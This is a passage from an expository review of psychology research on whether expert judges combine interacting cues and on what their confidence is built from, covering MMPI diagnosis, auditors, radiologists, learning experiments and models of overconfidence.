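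Yet the experts were no more accurate than the trainees. Their ratings correlated 0.285 with the hospital diagnoses on average, and the trainees' correlated 0.281. Ganzach argues that the MMPI scales predict these diagnoses so weakly that the choice of rule hardly affects accuracy. Scatter also had little effect on the ratings themselves. The full formula explained 58% of the variance in a typical clinician's ratings, and scatter accounted for about one percentage point of that.

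Ganzach's analysis of the diagnoses provides almost no evidence about whether the experts' extra attention to high scores was a mistake. When Ganzach fitted the same formula to the diagnoses, scatter had no statistically significant effect, but the test had less than a 10% chance of detecting an effect of the size estimated. The corresponding test on the clinicians' ratings had about a 99% chance, because the scales predict ratings much better than they predict diagnoses.

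A second analysis, Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, found that scatter had some validity when calculated separately for the scales linked to psychosis and those linked to neurosis. Psychosis was more likely when scatter was high among the psychotic scales, and slightly less likely when it was high among the neurotic scales. A single measure of scatter for the whole profile mixes these opposite effects. Ganzach points out that one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis at the time, so the highest score deserved extra weight.

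Adding the two scatter measures to the best additive formula raised its correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another, with the weights for each set estimated on the other. Clinicians who gave more weight to psychotic scatter also tended to have a higher C (the correlation across the 29 clinicians was 0.57). So useful combinations existed in this task, and some clinicians used them. But the cues interacted so weakly that even perfect use of these two patterns would have made little difference, which limits what Meehl's data can show about tasks where the right answer depends heavily on a combination.

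### Why additive formulas fit so well

Low percentages for interactions support the second premise less strongly than they seem to, because an additive formula can fit a judge's verdicts even when the judge doesn't reach them by adding up the cues.

Suppose a judge scores a job applicant from 1 to 5 on skill and on effort, and multiplies the two. Under this rule effort matters five times as much for the most skilled applicant as for the least skilled, so the cues interact in every verdict. If all 25 combinations occur equally often, the best additive formula is

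3 × skill + 3 × effort − 9

and it explains 90% of the variance in the judge's verdicts. Only 10% is left for the interaction, which is about the figure for the radiologists. The formula still makes sizeable errors. It gives 9 to an applicant with scores of 5 and 1, whom the judge gives 5, and it gives 21 to one with two 5s, whom the judge gives 25.

Goldberg reports a 1961 experiment that shows the same thing with a real person. Yntema and Torgerson taught people a rule in which size, shape and colour interacted, repeatedly showing them all 180 combinations with feedback. By the end, one participant's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct answers. An additive formula fitted to that participant's answers correlated 0.89 with them, even though the rule was interactive. Goldberg took this as evidence for replacing judges with formulas. The result also means that a good additive fit is poor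 evidence that either the task or the judge is additive.

How much an additive formula misses depends on the kind of interaction. In the earlier table of two-valued cues, the interaction accounts for 10% of the predictable variance where the second cue changes the strength of the first from 90% to 70%. It accounts for half in the flu example, 90% where the second cue reverses the first, and all of it under the exclusive-or rule. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even additive formulas with random weights can outperform human judges. However, the cues in this research were coded so that a higher value always pointed in the same direction, which isn't possible where cues reverse each other.

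The estimate also depends on the index used. For the second of Slovic's stockbrokers, combinations made up 5% by share of variance but 19% by size of effect. Slovic also considered a third method, which counts a cue's separate effect as part of the combination whenever that cue interacts with another. By that method, the share was 85% for this broker and 36% for the first. The third method surely overstates the role of combinations, since a cue can have a large effect of its own and a small interaction. But because the estimates for the same 128 ratings range from 5% to 85%, no single percentage can establish how much a judge relies on combinations.

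### Looking for a particular combination

Auditing researchers began with the same method and got the same result. In a 1974 study by Ashton, auditors evaluated a company's internal controls, and interactions explained an average of 6.4% of the variance in their judgments. Brown and Solomon objected that the tasks in this work may not have required auditors to combine cues, and that the researchers had looked through every possible interaction without predicting which ones a sensible auditor would show.

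Brown and Solomon therefore chose a task where professional knowledge implies a specific interaction. An auditor wants to know whether the customer debts in a company's accounts really exist. The auditor can write to the customers for confirmation, or check the sales records and watch whether the payments arrive. Either procedure gives good evidence, but once the auditor has completed one, the other adds little, whereas an additive rule would count both in full.

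The participants were 95 auditors with three to four years' experience at one firm. Each saw 16 checklists showing which procedures colleagues had completed, and rated the risk of non-existent debts from 0 to 100. The ratings of 79 auditors showed an interaction of some kind, and those of 46 showed the predicted one. For those 46, the predicted interaction explained an average of 12.7% of the variance, twice the total for all interactions in Ashton's study. It had the predicted form for 45 of them. Among those 45, the average risk rating was significantly lower with one procedure complete than with neither, but completing both did not lower it significantly further.

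The figure of 79 is somewhat uncertain because the design used 16 ratings to estimate 15 effects, which left no independent measure of random error. The researchers instead counted any effect that explained more than 4% of the variance, and error alone will push some interactions past that threshold. But error would not favour the predicted interaction over the others, and the next most common interaction appeared in only 24 auditors. The figure may even be too low, because nearly half the participants came from another experiment that had classified them as not using combinations of cues.

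Leaving the interaction out of an auditor's formula changed the predicted risk by about 9 points on average. For the nine auditors for whom the interaction mattered most, the formula without it predicted a risk of 2.5 when both procedures were complete, while the formula with it predicted 18.2. Underestimating risk in this way could lead an auditor to stop checking too soon.

So professionals can use a combination of cues when they know the reason for it. But about half of these auditors did not show the predicted interaction, even though the task was designed to bring it out and earlier questions had prompted them to think about what each procedure was for. The experiment had no right answers, so it cannot show whether the auditors who combined the cues judged risk more accurately.

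### When the reading of a cue depends on the diagnosis

Policy capturing assumes that the judge first reads each cue and then combines the readings. But a radiologist looking at a film has to decide whether each sign is present, and that decision may already depend on the rest of the case. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) tested this with chest X-rays of young children, half of whom had bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways.

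In the first experiment, three leading pediatric radiologists read 50 films twice, a week apart, and marked five signs of the disease as present, absent or equivocal. The researchers did not ask for a diagnosis. The radiologists often changed their minds between readings, and their changes on a given film tended to go in the same direction, either towards the disease or away from it. If they had judged each sign separately, the changes on a film would have gone in both directions. The radiologists seemed to form an overall impression and judge doubtful signs to fit it.

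The second experiment changed the impression directly by giving four expert radiologists a short clinical note with each film. For the ambiguous films, the note described either a child with fever, cough and rapid breathing or a well child having a routine check before surgery, and different radiologists saw the same film with different notes. On ambiguous films of healthy children, the radiologists marked the average sign as present or equivocal 28% of the time with the note describing illness and 14% with the note describing a routine check. On ambiguous films of children with bronchiolitis, the note made little difference (32% and 34%, respectively).

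The method of Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer could not detect this kind of combination, because they gave the radiologists the signs ready-made. A radiologist who only adds up the signs could still have combined them with the clinical note while reading the film. The premise that judges weigh cues one by one is therefore less secure for raw material such as images or text than for lists of scores. Such combining may not help, however. Norman and colleagues point out that context can properly decide how to read a borderline sign, but they could not establish from their data whether the note made the radiologists better at telling sick children from healthy ones or just more inclined to see disease.

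### Learning combinations from feedback

Professionals bring training and theories to a task, which makes it hard to tell whether they could have discovered a combination of cues on their own. In laboratory experiments, people start without such knowledge and learn from seeing the right answers. Edgell and colleagues asked 181 students to diagnose two types of flu from symptoms represented by a figure's colour (red or blue), shape (circle or triangle) and size (small or large). The students saw the correct answer after each diagnosis. Each student completed 400 trials, and the researchers analysed the last 80, when learning had levelled off.

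The task had three versions. In the first, size showed which of the other two cues to follow. With one size, colour was right 90% of the time and shape was useless, and with the other size the reverse was true. The other two versions were controls that followed the flu example but added an irrelevant cue. In one, size showed whether colour was informative and shape never mattered, and in the other, colour and shape swapped roles.

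To measure each student's use of a cue or combination, Edgell and colleagues calculated a weight with the same arithmetic that splits the flu probabilities into separate terms. A weight of 0 means the student's answers do not vary with the cue or combination, and 0.5 means they depend on it completely. Every relevant cue and combination had a validity of 0.2 on this scale, so all of them were equally informative.

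Because the terms are independent, the average weights also give the students' accuracy:

accuracy = 0.5 + 2 × sum of (validity × use)

The last three columns of the table follow from that formula and from the design.

| What size shows | Use of each relevant cue | Use of each relevant combination | Students' accuracy | Best accuracy ignoring size | Best accuracy using size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
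| Whether to follow colour or shape | 0.16 | 0.11 | 72% | 70% | 90% |
| Whether colour is informative | 0.21 | 0.04 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Whether shape is informative | 0.11 | 0.07 | 57% | 70% | 70% |

In every version, the students learned something about the combinations but used them less than the single cues. Their weights in the first version imply that they followed the informative cue 77% of the time and the uninformative one 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had ignored it. A student who always followed the informative cue would have had a weight of 0.25 on all four terms and been right 90% of the time. The students did barely better than someone who used colour and shape perfectly but ignored size.

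Edgell and colleagues had predicted that students would use combinations more in the first version, although it is more complex. They reasoned that cues that show where else to look are common in everyday life, as when a symptom leads a doctor to order one test instead of another. But there may be a simpler explanation. Taking size into account can raise accuracy by 20 points in the first version but not at all in the control versions, where a student who always follows the one relevant cue already does as well as possible. The low weights of 0.04 and 0.07 may reflect this lack of benefit. The gap between 0.16 and 0.11 in the first version is better evidence that people underuse combinations, because using the combination there could improve accuracy.

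In earlier experiments that Edgell and colleagues review, people showed the same preference for single cues. They gave combinations less weight as the task became more complex, and more weight when the cues formed a single whole than when they appeared separately.

### Addition by default, and memory for cases

Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008), in *Information Integration in Multiple Cue Judgment*, offer an explanation for this preference. When people think a judgment through, they consider one cue at a time and adjust a running estimate, which amounts to addition. When the cues do not combine additively, people can instead remember earlier cases and judge a new one by its resemblance to them. Someone who remembers that black squares belonged to one category and white squares to the other can follow an exclusive-or rule without having worked it out. In three experiments, participants relied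 more on memory for cases when the cues did not combine additively, as this account predicts.

Memory of this kind also plays a part in real diagnosis. Norman and colleagues cite dermatology research in which seeing the same or a similar case earlier changed accuracy by 10% to 15%, even two weeks later. But judges can draw on memory for a combination only if they have met something like it before. Edgell's students saw each of eight figures about 50 times, whereas Slovic's brokers faced eleven cues with 2,048 possible combinations, and no one could have met more than a fraction of those often enough to learn from them. This may be one reason people use combinations less when there are more cues.

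The form of the feedback also matters. In *Learning from Experience in Nonlinear Environments*, Soyer and Hogarth (2015) asked people to estimate the chance of success in a competition, where simply adding up the information gives wrong answers. The feedback was immediate and accurate, but participants who learned only the outcome, such as who had won, did not improve. Those who learned the correct probability improved modestly, and a group that also had a memory aid did substantially better. When the researchers changed the task so that adding was correct, people learned to estimate more accurately. "Nonlinear" covers curved relations as well as interactions, so the experiment is partly indirect evidence about interacting cues.

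People learn less from outcomes than from probabilities, because a single win is compatible with almost any chance of winning. Most professionals get outcomes at best, and often get them late or not at all. Goldberg describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who assesses callers and hears only irregularly what became of them. The psychologist would find it very hard to discover even a strong interaction from experience, such as one between a caller's history and the availability of a weapon, and would have to learn it from someone else.

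## What confidence is built from

Judges who underuse combinations of cues may still be less confident in the cases where a neglected combination matters. If so, the third premise of the argument would be false. Psychologists disagree about what people base their confidence on, and their accounts have different implications for interacting cues. Few of the experiments behind these accounts varied whether cues interacted, so most of these implications are inferences.

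To compare the accounts, suppose that 30% of patients with an infection recover within a week untreated, and that either of two drugs alone raises this to 70%. The drugs block each other, so only 30% of patients who take both recover. A doctor who has only seen the drugs used separately must predict whether a patient taking both will recover.

### Reading out the evidence

In the simplest account, the verdict and the confidence come from the same evidence. Someone who judges which of two lines is longer has a noisy impression of the difference. The direction of the impression gives the verdict, and its size gives the confidence. Signal detection theory makes this exact. If the two answers are equally likely and impressions vary around each with a standard deviation of 1, then

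chance that the verdict is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′ × x))

where x is the distance of the impression from the neutral point. With a d′ of 1, an impression half a unit from neutral gives a verdict that is right 62% of the time, and an impression two units away gives one that is right 88% of the time.

Rahnev found that most changes to an image move confidence and accuracy together. That finding supports this account, since the two would move together if both depended on a single quantity.

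But a readout can reflect only the evidence as the judge has combined it. Each drug alone raises the odds of recovery from 3:7 to 7:3, a factor of 5.4. A doctor who counts both drugs in full multiplies by that factor twice, gets odds of almost 13 to 1, and predicts recovery with 93% confidence. The prediction is right 30% of the time. The doctor's confidence accurately reflects the combined evidence, but it is highest in the cases where the verdict is usually wrong.

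In the flu example, the doctor who ignores cue 2 has equally strong evidence in every case, so the doctor's confidence never changes. On this account, confidence reflects an interaction only if the judge at least partly used it in reaching the verdict. A readout may also fail to reflect integration noise, the errors made while combining the cues.

### The usual validity of one cue

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, propose that people usually rely on a single cue. In their example, a person must decide which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person first tries to remember the answer, and is certain if that works. Otherwise, the person thinks of a wider class of cases, such as all German cities, and checks cues, starting with the most valid, until one separates the two cities. One such cue is whether a city has a team in the top soccer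 league. In pairs of large West German cities where only one had such a team, that city was the larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this picks the city with the team and states 91% confidence. If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses and states 50% confidence.

The flu doctor who ignores cue 2 behaves this way. Such a person is calibrated as long as the questions are a fair sample of the cases from which they learned the cue's validity. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore argued that earlier experiments found overconfidence because test writers favored tricky questions.

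To check this, they gave 80 students in Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 city questions, one for every possible pair from a random sample of 25 large West German cities. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' mean confidence was 66.7% and they were right 52.9% of the time. On the city questions, their mean confidence was 70.8% and they were right 71.7% of the time, so the overconfidence disappeared. But the city questions were easier, which could also explain the difference. When the researchers selected 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the overconfidence returned. This rules out the topic as the cause, but does not show whether the cause was trickiness or difficulty.

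After each block of 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had answered correctly. In the general-knowledge block, their confidence in individual answers implied about seven more correct answers than they had, but their estimates of the total were on average only about one too low. Apparently people can know that a test has many misleading questions without lowering their confidence in any one answer. A judge who has learned that a certain kind of case is deceptive might likewise remain just as confident in each verdict.

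In the drug example, a doctor who relies on one cue reports 70% confidence but is right 30% of the time. The doctor could avoid this error by using a narrower class of cases, patients on both drugs, in which the drugs' usual validity does not apply. In the theory, a second cue can therefore affect confidence by changing which class of cases comes to mind. But someone who has never seen the combination has no narrower class to think of.

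### Strength without weight

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, distinguish the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, from its weight, which is how much it deserves trust. A warm letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but its weight depends on the writer's credibility. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarises the hypothesis that people attend to strength and too little to weight. This would make them overconfident when strong evidence deserves little trust, and underconfident when weak evidence deserves a lot.

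This account bears on interacting cues more directly than the others, because strength and weight themselves interact. The writer's credibility says little about the candidate, but it changes how much the warmth of the letter means. An experiment with dice shows the same structure in numbers. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, secretly chose one of two cups at random. The dice in the white cup had six white sides and four blue ones, and those in the blue cup had the reverse. The experimenters rolled all the dice in the chosen cup and announced how many had come up white and how many blue. Each extra white die multiplies the odds of the white cup by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so when white is ahead,

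log odds of the white cup = number of dice × lead of white as a share of the dice × log 1.5

The lead is the strength of the evidence and the number of dice is its weight. The two are multiplied, so they interact. The number of dice favours neither cup by itself, just as cue 2 favours neither flu, but it determines how much a given lead is worth. Five white dice out of five imply an 88% chance of the white cup, and so do eleven out of seventeen. (A participant who simply subtracts the blue dice from the white ones needs no interaction, since the difference is five in both cases. Whether cues interact can depend on how the judge describes them.)

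Griffin and Tversky's original experiment asked people to imagine such samples. The average answer was 92.5% after a small, one-sided sample and 64.5% after a larger, more even one, though both samples implied 88%. Across all the comparisons, people's answers for such pairs of samples differed by 20.6 points on average, when they should have been the same.

Antoniou and colleagues repeated the test with 111 people in Durham, who watched real dice and bet real money. The researchers inferred each person's probabilities from the bets. The average gap was 12.3 points when they assumed people were indifferent to risk, and 6.1 points when they allowed for risk aversion. With that allowance, they also found no overconfidence. People moved too little from 50% after every kind of sample, and less after large samples than after small ones.

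So the third premise is right that confidence partly misses this interaction, but people need not be overconfident as a result. In the Durham experiment, people were underconfident throughout, and neglecting sample size changed only how underconfident they were.

Tversky thought that neglect of weight also explains confidence outside games of chance. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), an earlier report on the same research, describes people who predicted how they and someone they had just met would play a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They were overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. But neglect of weight is hard to establish as the cause in everyday cases like this, because nobody can calculate how much confidence the evidence justifies.

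### Agreement among cues

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky identified agreement between cues as another source of confidence. They asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. Participants were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, whose scores usually agreed.

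That is the wrong way round. If each of two tests correlates r with grades and the tests correlate ρ with each other, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation R with grades, where

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

If two tests each correlate 0.4 with grades, together they predict grades with a correlation of 0.57 when they are uncorrelated with each other, but only 0.42 when they correlate 0.8. The second of two highly correlated tests mostly repeats the first, so its agreement makes the evidence more coherent but adds little information.

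Kahneman and Tversky's tests were redundant, and nothing suggests that they interacted. But their finding implies that agreement between cues could also mislead judges when the cues interact. For the doctor whose patient is on two drugs, both cues seem to predict recovery, although together they predict the opposite. The auditors in Brown and Solomon's experiment faced a milder version of this problem, because two completed checks seem to give twice the reassurance of one but give only a little more. Under an exclusive-or rule, the answer is always no when two cues agree, even if each cue looks like a reason for yes.

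Basing confidence on whether cues agree can also make people too cautious. Under an exclusive-or rule, the answer is certainly yes when exactly one of two cues is present, but a judge who reads the cues one by one sees a conflict and may report low confidence. Whether ignoring an interaction raises or lowers confidence on average would then depend on how often the cues appear to agree.

### The neglected alternative

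A further possibility is that people ask how well the evidence fits the answer they favour and forget to ask how well it fits the other one. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, models this with a formula. Let X be the support for the favoured answer when a person considers it alone, and Y the support for the alternative, both between 0 and 1. Then

confidence = X / (X + Y)^w

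where w is the attention that the person gives to the alternative. When w is 1, confidence is the favoured answer's share of the total support, which is McKenzie's standard of correctness. If X and Y are both 0.8, for instance, confidence is 50%. When w is 0, the alternative drops out and confidence is 80%.

A person who ignores the alternative misses the evidence against it as well as the evidence for it. McKenzie argues that this still causes overconfidence because people who report high confidence implicitly assume a weak alternative, and on average it is stronger than they assume. Someone who reports 70% because X is 0.7 is right only if Y is 0.3. If Y is 0.5, the correct figure is 0.7/1.2 = 58%. In McKenzie's simulation of all 9,801 combinations of X and Y from 0.01 to 0.99, overconfidence was zero with full attention to the alternative, 3.7 points with w at 0.5, and 11.8 points when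 the alternative had no influence.

McKenzie also reanalysed two experiments on simulated medical diagnosis. In the first, a group that took the alternative illness into account was overconfident by 12.5 points, and a group that underweighted it was overconfident by 17.5. The groups were about equally confident (79% and 77%), but the first group chose the better-supported illness more often, so considering the alternative helped mainly by improving verdicts. In the second experiment, encouraging participants to consider both illnesses cut overconfidence from 20.9 points to 13.8 in the group that had neglected the alternative, partly by lowering confidence and partly by improving verdicts.

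In an earlier experiment, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose an answer and then write a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Of these tasks, only writing a reason against the answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. In a companion experiment, people listed reasons on both sides before choosing. According to McKenzie's summary, reasons for the chosen answer affected confidence most, followed by reasons against the rejected one, while reasons against the choice had almost no effect.

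Considering the alternative can reveal some interactions. A flu doctor who asked how common the first value of cue 1 is in each type of flu could discover that it is sometimes uninformative, but only by making the comparison separately for patients with cue 2 at its second value. The doctor would do that only if they suspected that cue 2 matters. Likewise, "the drugs may block each other" is a strong reason against predicting recovery, but only a doctor who already knows of the interaction could list it.

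### The answer most people would give

The accounts so far do not explain why many people can be confidently wrong about the same case. Koriat's *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* offers an explanation called the self-consistency model, in which people treat agreement among their own thoughts as a sign that they are right.

1. A question brings to mind various considerations, each favouring one answer. People with similar experience draw them from much the same pool.
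2. Each person samples a few. Koriat's calculations assume seven.
3. The person chooses the answer that most of them favour.
4. Confidence depends on how one-sided the sample was, which the person senses partly from how quickly and easily the choice came.

Suppose that three quarters of the pool favours answer A. Then 93% of people will draw a sample with a majority for A and choose it, and on average 5.4 of their seven considerations will support that choice. The other 7% will choose B with an average of only 4.2 considerations in support, because samples that go against the pool's majority usually do so narrowly. People who give the popular answer are therefore more confident than people who give the unpopular one.

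None of these steps depends on which answer is correct. The majority who choose A are more confident than the minority who choose B, whether or not A is correct. Confidence follows accuracy only because the majority is right on most questions.

To test this, Koriat used a pilot study to find questions that most people get wrong. In the first experiment, 39 students judged which of two line drawings was longer and rated their confidence, going through the same 40 pairs five times. Most students were right about 32 of the pairs and wrong about the other eight. The average gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 for the pairs most students got right and −0.25 for the other eight, where students tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A second experiment, in which 41 students compared the areas of shapes, gave 0.30 and −0.34. Confidence in the first round also predicted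 whether a student would make the same choice again later, as expected if confidence reflects how consistent a person's own considerations are.

The students in the second experiment had a mean confidence of 73% and were right 57% of the time. They gave the same answer on the second round 80% of the time. Their confidence was therefore closer to their consistency than to their accuracy. The 16 points of overconfidence can't be generalized to people's other judgments, because Koriat included so many deceptive pairs. In a third experiment, 26 students could bet up to ten shekels on each answer. On deceptive pairs, they bet more on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

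Koriat concludes that people have no privileged access to the strength of the evidence in perception or memory. The reversal does show that confidence does not detect the truth directly. But it would also occur if confidence reflected the strength of misleading evidence. If a pair of drawings creates impressions that mostly favor the wrong answer, wrong verdicts will come from stronger impressions than right ones. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a count of considerations is itself a kind of evidence.

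Koriat did not study interacting cues, but we can infer from the model how a neglected interaction could create questions that most people get wrong. If most judges weigh cues one by one, the considerations they share will be about single cues. For the patient on two drugs, most considerations will favour recovery ("the first drug works", "so does the second"), so most doctors will predict it. They will be wrong about the 70% of such patients who do not recover, and they will be more confident than the few doctors who do not predict recovery.

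A misleading cue can make most judges wrong about a case even without an interaction. When patients take only one drug, most doctors will be wrong about the three in ten who don't recover, but the cues don't distinguish those patients from the rest. With an interaction, the errors are concentrated in a group of patients whom the cues do identify, so a doctor who knew of the interaction could avoid them. The same is true when one cue reverses what another indicates, as with trading volume and share price for Slovic's stockbroker.

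In the model, an interaction can also affect confidence without changing the verdict. If some doctors vaguely remember a warning about the two drugs, that memory is added to the considerations against recovery. The considerations for recovery may still outnumber them, but by a smaller margin, so confidence drops. The third premise is therefore most plausible when judges are completely unaware of the interaction, and less plausible when they know of it but give it too little weight.

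### When judges receive more cues

To study how confidence changes as judges learn more about a case, Oskamp, in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), gave 32 judges a real patient's case history in four instalments. The judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students in psychology and six undergraduates. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-choice questions about the patient's behaviour and attitudes and stated their confidence.

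| | After the first instalment | After the fourth instalment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 33% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 26% | 28% |
| Overconfidence | 7 points | 25 points |

Guessing would have been 20% accurate. The judges also changed fewer answers with each instalment, as if they had settled on a view of the patient and were fitting the new material into it. However, all the questions concerned one patient. If this patient behaved in ways that the history did not suggest, the experiment would understate how much clinicians gain from more information.

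In *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (2008), Tsai, Klayman and Hastie asked college football fans to predict the results of many games from statistics about the teams, which were not named. The fans saw six cues at first and six more in each later round, up to 30. Their mean confidence rose from roughly 69% to 79%, while their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers concluded that people do not allow for their own limited ability to use extra information.

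More information can make people less accurate. In *The Illusion of Knowledge* (2007), Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict the winners of professional basketball games from the teams' records and the halftime scores. Half also learned the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate, because the fans relied less on the statistics and tended to pick familiar teams even when they were unlikely to win. In a version with real betting, fans who knew the names earned less money, yet believed the names had helped.

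These results fit poorly with the idea that people stop at the first useful cue, since later cues raised the judges' confidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues restrict their theory to quick answers, though, and these judges had time to think. Agreement among cues explains the rise more easily. Football statistics overlap heavily, since a team that scores often also tends to win often, so each new number is likely to confirm the impression from the earlier ones. Something similar may happen when long explanations raise people's confidence in AI answers.

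Neglected interactions are another possible cause. Among n cues there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs that could interact. Six cues form 15 pairs, and 30 cues form 435. As the number of cues grew fivefold, the number of possible interactions grew 29-fold, far beyond what any forecaster could check. If many of those interactions were real and important, forecasters would miss a growing share of what the cues could tell them, while each cue taken singly still added to their confidence.

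But none of the three studies established whether the cues interacted, and judges could fail to benefit from extra cues for simpler reasons. The cues might repeat each other, or judges might give useless ones too much weight, as the basketball fans did with team names. To isolate the effect of interaction, a study would add the same number of equally informative cues in two conditions, with interactions in only one.

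### Finding the cues that sway confidence

Such a test would also need to identify which cues affect confidence and which affect accuracy. *Bird's-Eye View of Cue Integration* (Ackerman, 2023) describes a way to compare these effects for several cues at once. Each participant solves dozens of problems and rates their confidence in every answer. One regression predicts success from features of the problems, and another predicts confidence from the same features. If a feature has a different weight in the two regressions, confidence is biased with respect to that feature. To check that a difference is not due to chance, Ackerman puts both outcomes into a single regression and tests whether the feature's weight differs between them.

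In the first experiment, 76 people recruited online saw 54 pairs of shapes made of small squares and decided which shape had the longer perimeter or whether the two were equal. They were right 53% of the time, and their mean confidence was 80%. The weights below are in standard deviations. A weight of 0.41 means that when the feature is one standard deviation higher and the other features stay the same, success is 0.41 standard deviations higher.

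| Feature | Weight for success | Weight for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shape with the longer perimeter also has the larger area | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Difference in the number of edges | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Size of the rectangle behind the shapes | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| Time taken to answer | 0.02 | −0.07 |

People evidently used area as a guide to perimeter. They did far better when area led to the right answer than when it did not, but they were equally confident in both cases. Engineering students were right more often (63%), and so were people Ackerman taught to count the units along the edge (61% to 66%). In every group, agreement between area and perimeter still affected success much more than it affected confidence.

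The smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret. Success on a single problem is either 0 or 1, so it is a noisier measure than a confidence rating, and noise shrinks weights of this kind. Ackerman suggests this may be why the size of the rectangle appears to affect confidence more than success. Noise cannot explain the first row, where the weight for success is much larger than the weight for confidence.

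This task comes close to having interacting cues, although Ackerman does not describe it that way. Removing a square from the corner of a rectangle leaves the perimeter unchanged, while removing one from the middle of a side makes it two units longer. The effect of a missing square on the perimeter therefore depends on where the square is. A person who assumes that every missing square shortens the perimeter ignores this, and in Ackerman's data such a person would be wrong on many pairs without becoming any less confident.

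The inference has a gap, because the regressions did not include the locations of the missing squares or any products of cues. The method could include both. If a product of two cues predicted success but not confidence, that would show directly that people's confidence does not reflect the interaction.

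## Confidence in tasks where the right answer depends on a combination

Ackerman's results don't clearly show whether people missed an interaction or misjudged the perimeters for another reason. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting a rule that makes the right answer depend on a combination of cues. Few have both done this and asked people how confident they were. The closest experiment is in *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments* (Žauhar, Bajšanski and Domijan, 2016).

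### Three rules for eight figures

Students sorted eight figures into categories A and B. Each figure was black or white, a triangle or a square, and large or small. The students had to discover three of the six rules that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961.

- **One-feature rule:** black figures belong to A.
- **Exclusive-or rule:** black triangles and white squares belong to A, whatever their size.
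- **Rule with exceptions:** black figures belong to A, except that the small black square belongs to B and the small white triangle belongs to A.

The cues also interact under the rule with exceptions, although this isn't obvious from its wording. The category depends on colour for the large figures and on shape for the small ones, so size determines which cue to follow, as in one version of the flu task that Edgell and colleagues gave their students. Someone who looks only at colour gets six of the eight figures right under the rule with exceptions, but only four under the exclusive-or rule.

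In each block of trials, a student saw all eight figures once in random order. After each verdict, the student rated their confidence from 50% to 100% and then saw the right answer. The task ended after two perfect blocks in a row or after 20 blocks. Every student attempted all three rules in random order. The analysis covers 43 students.

### Overconfidence on the two harder rules

| Rule | Blocks needed | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | Overconfidence in verdicts actually given |
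|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 4.2 | 97.4% | 97.3% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 10.6 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Rule with exceptions | 15.9 | 75.2% | 81.8% | 7 points | 8 points |

The published averages cover all 20 blocks. If a student mastered a rule sooner, the researchers filled in the remaining blocks with 100% for both accuracy and confidence. This is common in research on category learning, but it pulls average overconfidence towards zero, especially for rules that people learn quickly.

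The last column of the table excludes the filled-in blocks, which contain no errors, so all the errors come from blocks the students actually did. Under the exclusive-or rule, the average student got 18.1% of the verdicts wrong across all 20 blocks, which is equivalent to 3.6 blocks of wrong verdicts. But the average student did only 10.6 blocks, so 34% of the verdicts in those blocks were wrong and accuracy was 66%. The same calculation gives a mean confidence of 74%. Under the rule with exceptions, confidence was 77% and accuracy was 69%.

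So the students were overconfident under both interacting rules, to about the same degree. Žauhar's (2015) doctoral thesis on the same experiment, *Metakognitivno nadgledanje tijekom kategorijalnog učenja*, also found no reliable difference in overconfidence between the two rules. Both were much harder than the one-feature rule, for which accuracy was 87% without the filled-in blocks. The overconfidence could therefore be due to the rules' difficulty (the hard-easy effect) rather than the interaction between features, particularly since Baranski and Petrusic also found overconfidence on difficult judgments of simple images.

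The thesis also gives averages for each block. In the first block, mean confidence was similar for all three rules (68%, 63% and 64%, in the order of the table), while accuracy was 72%, 48% and 57%. The students' initial confidence would have suited a one-feature rule. Perhaps they expected a simple rule, which would fit the idea that people carry over confidence from easier cases. The scale may also have contributed, because students who were guessing could not report less than 50%, so any error in their ratings had to be upward.

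### Right and wrong verdicts

Žauhar also compared each student's confidence in right and wrong verdicts. Under all three rules, students were more confident when they were right, but the difference fell from 30 points for the one-feature rule to 20 for the exclusive-or rule and 13 for the rule with exceptions. On this measure, resolution was worse when the cues interacted.

Some of that difference comes from how students learned. Under the one-feature rule, they made most of their errors in the first block or two, when they knew they were still guessing. A student could therefore show a large gap in confidence between right and wrong verdicts just by knowing that they had improved, without any sense of which figures they were getting wrong. Under the harder rules, students kept making errors for many blocks while their confidence rose.

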